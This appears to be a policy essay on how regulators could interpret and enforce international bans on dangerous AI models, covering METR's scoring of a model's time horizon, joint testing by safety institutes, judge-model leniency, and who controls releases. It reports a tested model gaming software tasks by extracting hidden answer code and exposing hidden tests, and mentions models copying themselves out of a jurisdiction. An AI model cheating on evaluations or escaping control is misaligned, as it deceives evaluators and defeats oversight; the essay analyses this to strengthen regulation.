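People can agree on the words of a ban and still mean different things by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at which words tend to appear near "safety" in AI policy documents from 2023 to 2025. The most closely associated word was "health" in EU documents, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments are regulating fundamentally different things. That goes too far, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the words near "safety" don't show how an official would decide a case. But the pattern is a reason to distrust a treaty that relies on the word "safety" alone.

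A numerical limit is clearer than a verbal one, but someone still has to measure whether a model has crossed it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it included code in its submissions to expose hidden tests.

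METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also worked out what would happen if it ignored those attempts or counted them as successes. Suppose five governments had banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under the invented 24-hour ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
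| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Illegal |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Illegal |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it could understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the cheating attempts out avoids having to assume whether the model would have succeeded, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes probably overstates the model's skill at software work, though under a ban meant to stop dangerous hacking, skill at breaking into the test may reasonably count as part of the danger.

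If the ban used METR's standard method, a model that cheated more would have a lower score and be more likely to pass. A developer could then benefit from leaving the cheating uncorrected.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The first two intervals both include 24 hours, so the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the developer had to show that the horizon was below 24 hours, it would fail even under the most favourable scoring, because the true figure could be as high as 40 hours. If the regulator had to show that the horizon was above 24 hours, it would fail under the first two methods, and under the third it would have to rely on an estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. A ban with a numerical limit should therefore specify how to score cheating and who has the burden of proof.

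METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If five regulators all depended on the developer in this way, their errors would be strongly correlated.

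### Joint testing by safety institutes

Safety institutes have begun to test models together, partly to find out why their results differ. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first attempt, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. The institutes compared their code and records and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After correction, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

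In a second test, on reading comprehension, the institutes' scores differed even though none of them had made a mistake to correct. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it only basic ones. The American score was 82.7, Singapore's was 77.5 and Britain's was 73.3. If a ban had applied above 80, only the American institute would have found a breach. The ban would have to specify whether it applied to a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Best performance seems right for dangerous abilities, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will also work on the instructions.

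*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later exercise that tested, in nine languages, whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Even human assessors who read the same record sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had done harm. Some of their questions were about what the rule meant, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

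The institutes also used two AI models as judges. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human assessors' in 15% to 36% of cases and the other's in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it but some judge models passed it. If all five bodies in the calculation used the same lenient judge, they would miss many of the same breaches.

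The institutes' network now has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed evaluators should publish their methods so that others can repeat a test. They had not settled how much to disclose when a method could help people misuse a model. By July they had completed their first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to make test settings and scoring comparable. They still planned to work on guidance for agents.

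The guidance could eventually affect enforcement. The EU's AI Office, which can act on its findings, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the exercise on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). But members also have national interests to protect. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

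In joint testing, institutes that copy each other's methods also copy each other's blind spots. They would do better to agree on how to score results but choose their own prompts, tasks and judges. For example, all five could count cheating as failure, while each set tasks the others had not seen. They could then share their full records, so that a breach found by one institute would count even if the other four had missed it.

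### Who controls the release

The harm that a ban is meant to prevent often determines whether the strictest or the most lenient body controls a release. If a company runs a model on its own servers and offers it country by country, each regulator controls its own market. A lenient reading in Canada then does limited damage in Britain, and the two regulators can learn from each other's results. The same is true of many nudification apps, although users can get around national blocks.

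If a company publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can copy them, so the country with the most lenient reading decides for everyone. The same applies if a model can copy itself out of the country where it is running. In these cases, adding regulators, even competent ones, would make the world less safe unless each could stop a release everywhere. At the error rates used above, one regulator lets out 20% of illegal models, two let out 36% and five let out 67%.

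A strict country can sometimes control a release beyond its borders, because a developer may not want to lose a large market or may need chips that the country supplies. In the EU, one authority's restriction under the AI Act extends to every member state if nobody objects in time. In such cases, having several bodies interpret a ban can make it safer, provided their tests differ and companies can get wrongful refusals reviewed quickly. Without that review, the strictest body could keep lawful models off the market for years.

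For a ban on models whose escape nobody could reverse, governments should therefore agree on one minimum reading and let each regulator apply a stricter one at home. They should also require a worldwide pause when any two regulators report a breach on separate evidence. Requiring two reports would make the rule harder for one government to abuse than giving each a veto. The rule would work only if the developer's home country enforced the pause, because other governments could close their own markets but could not stop the developer from publishing the weights.
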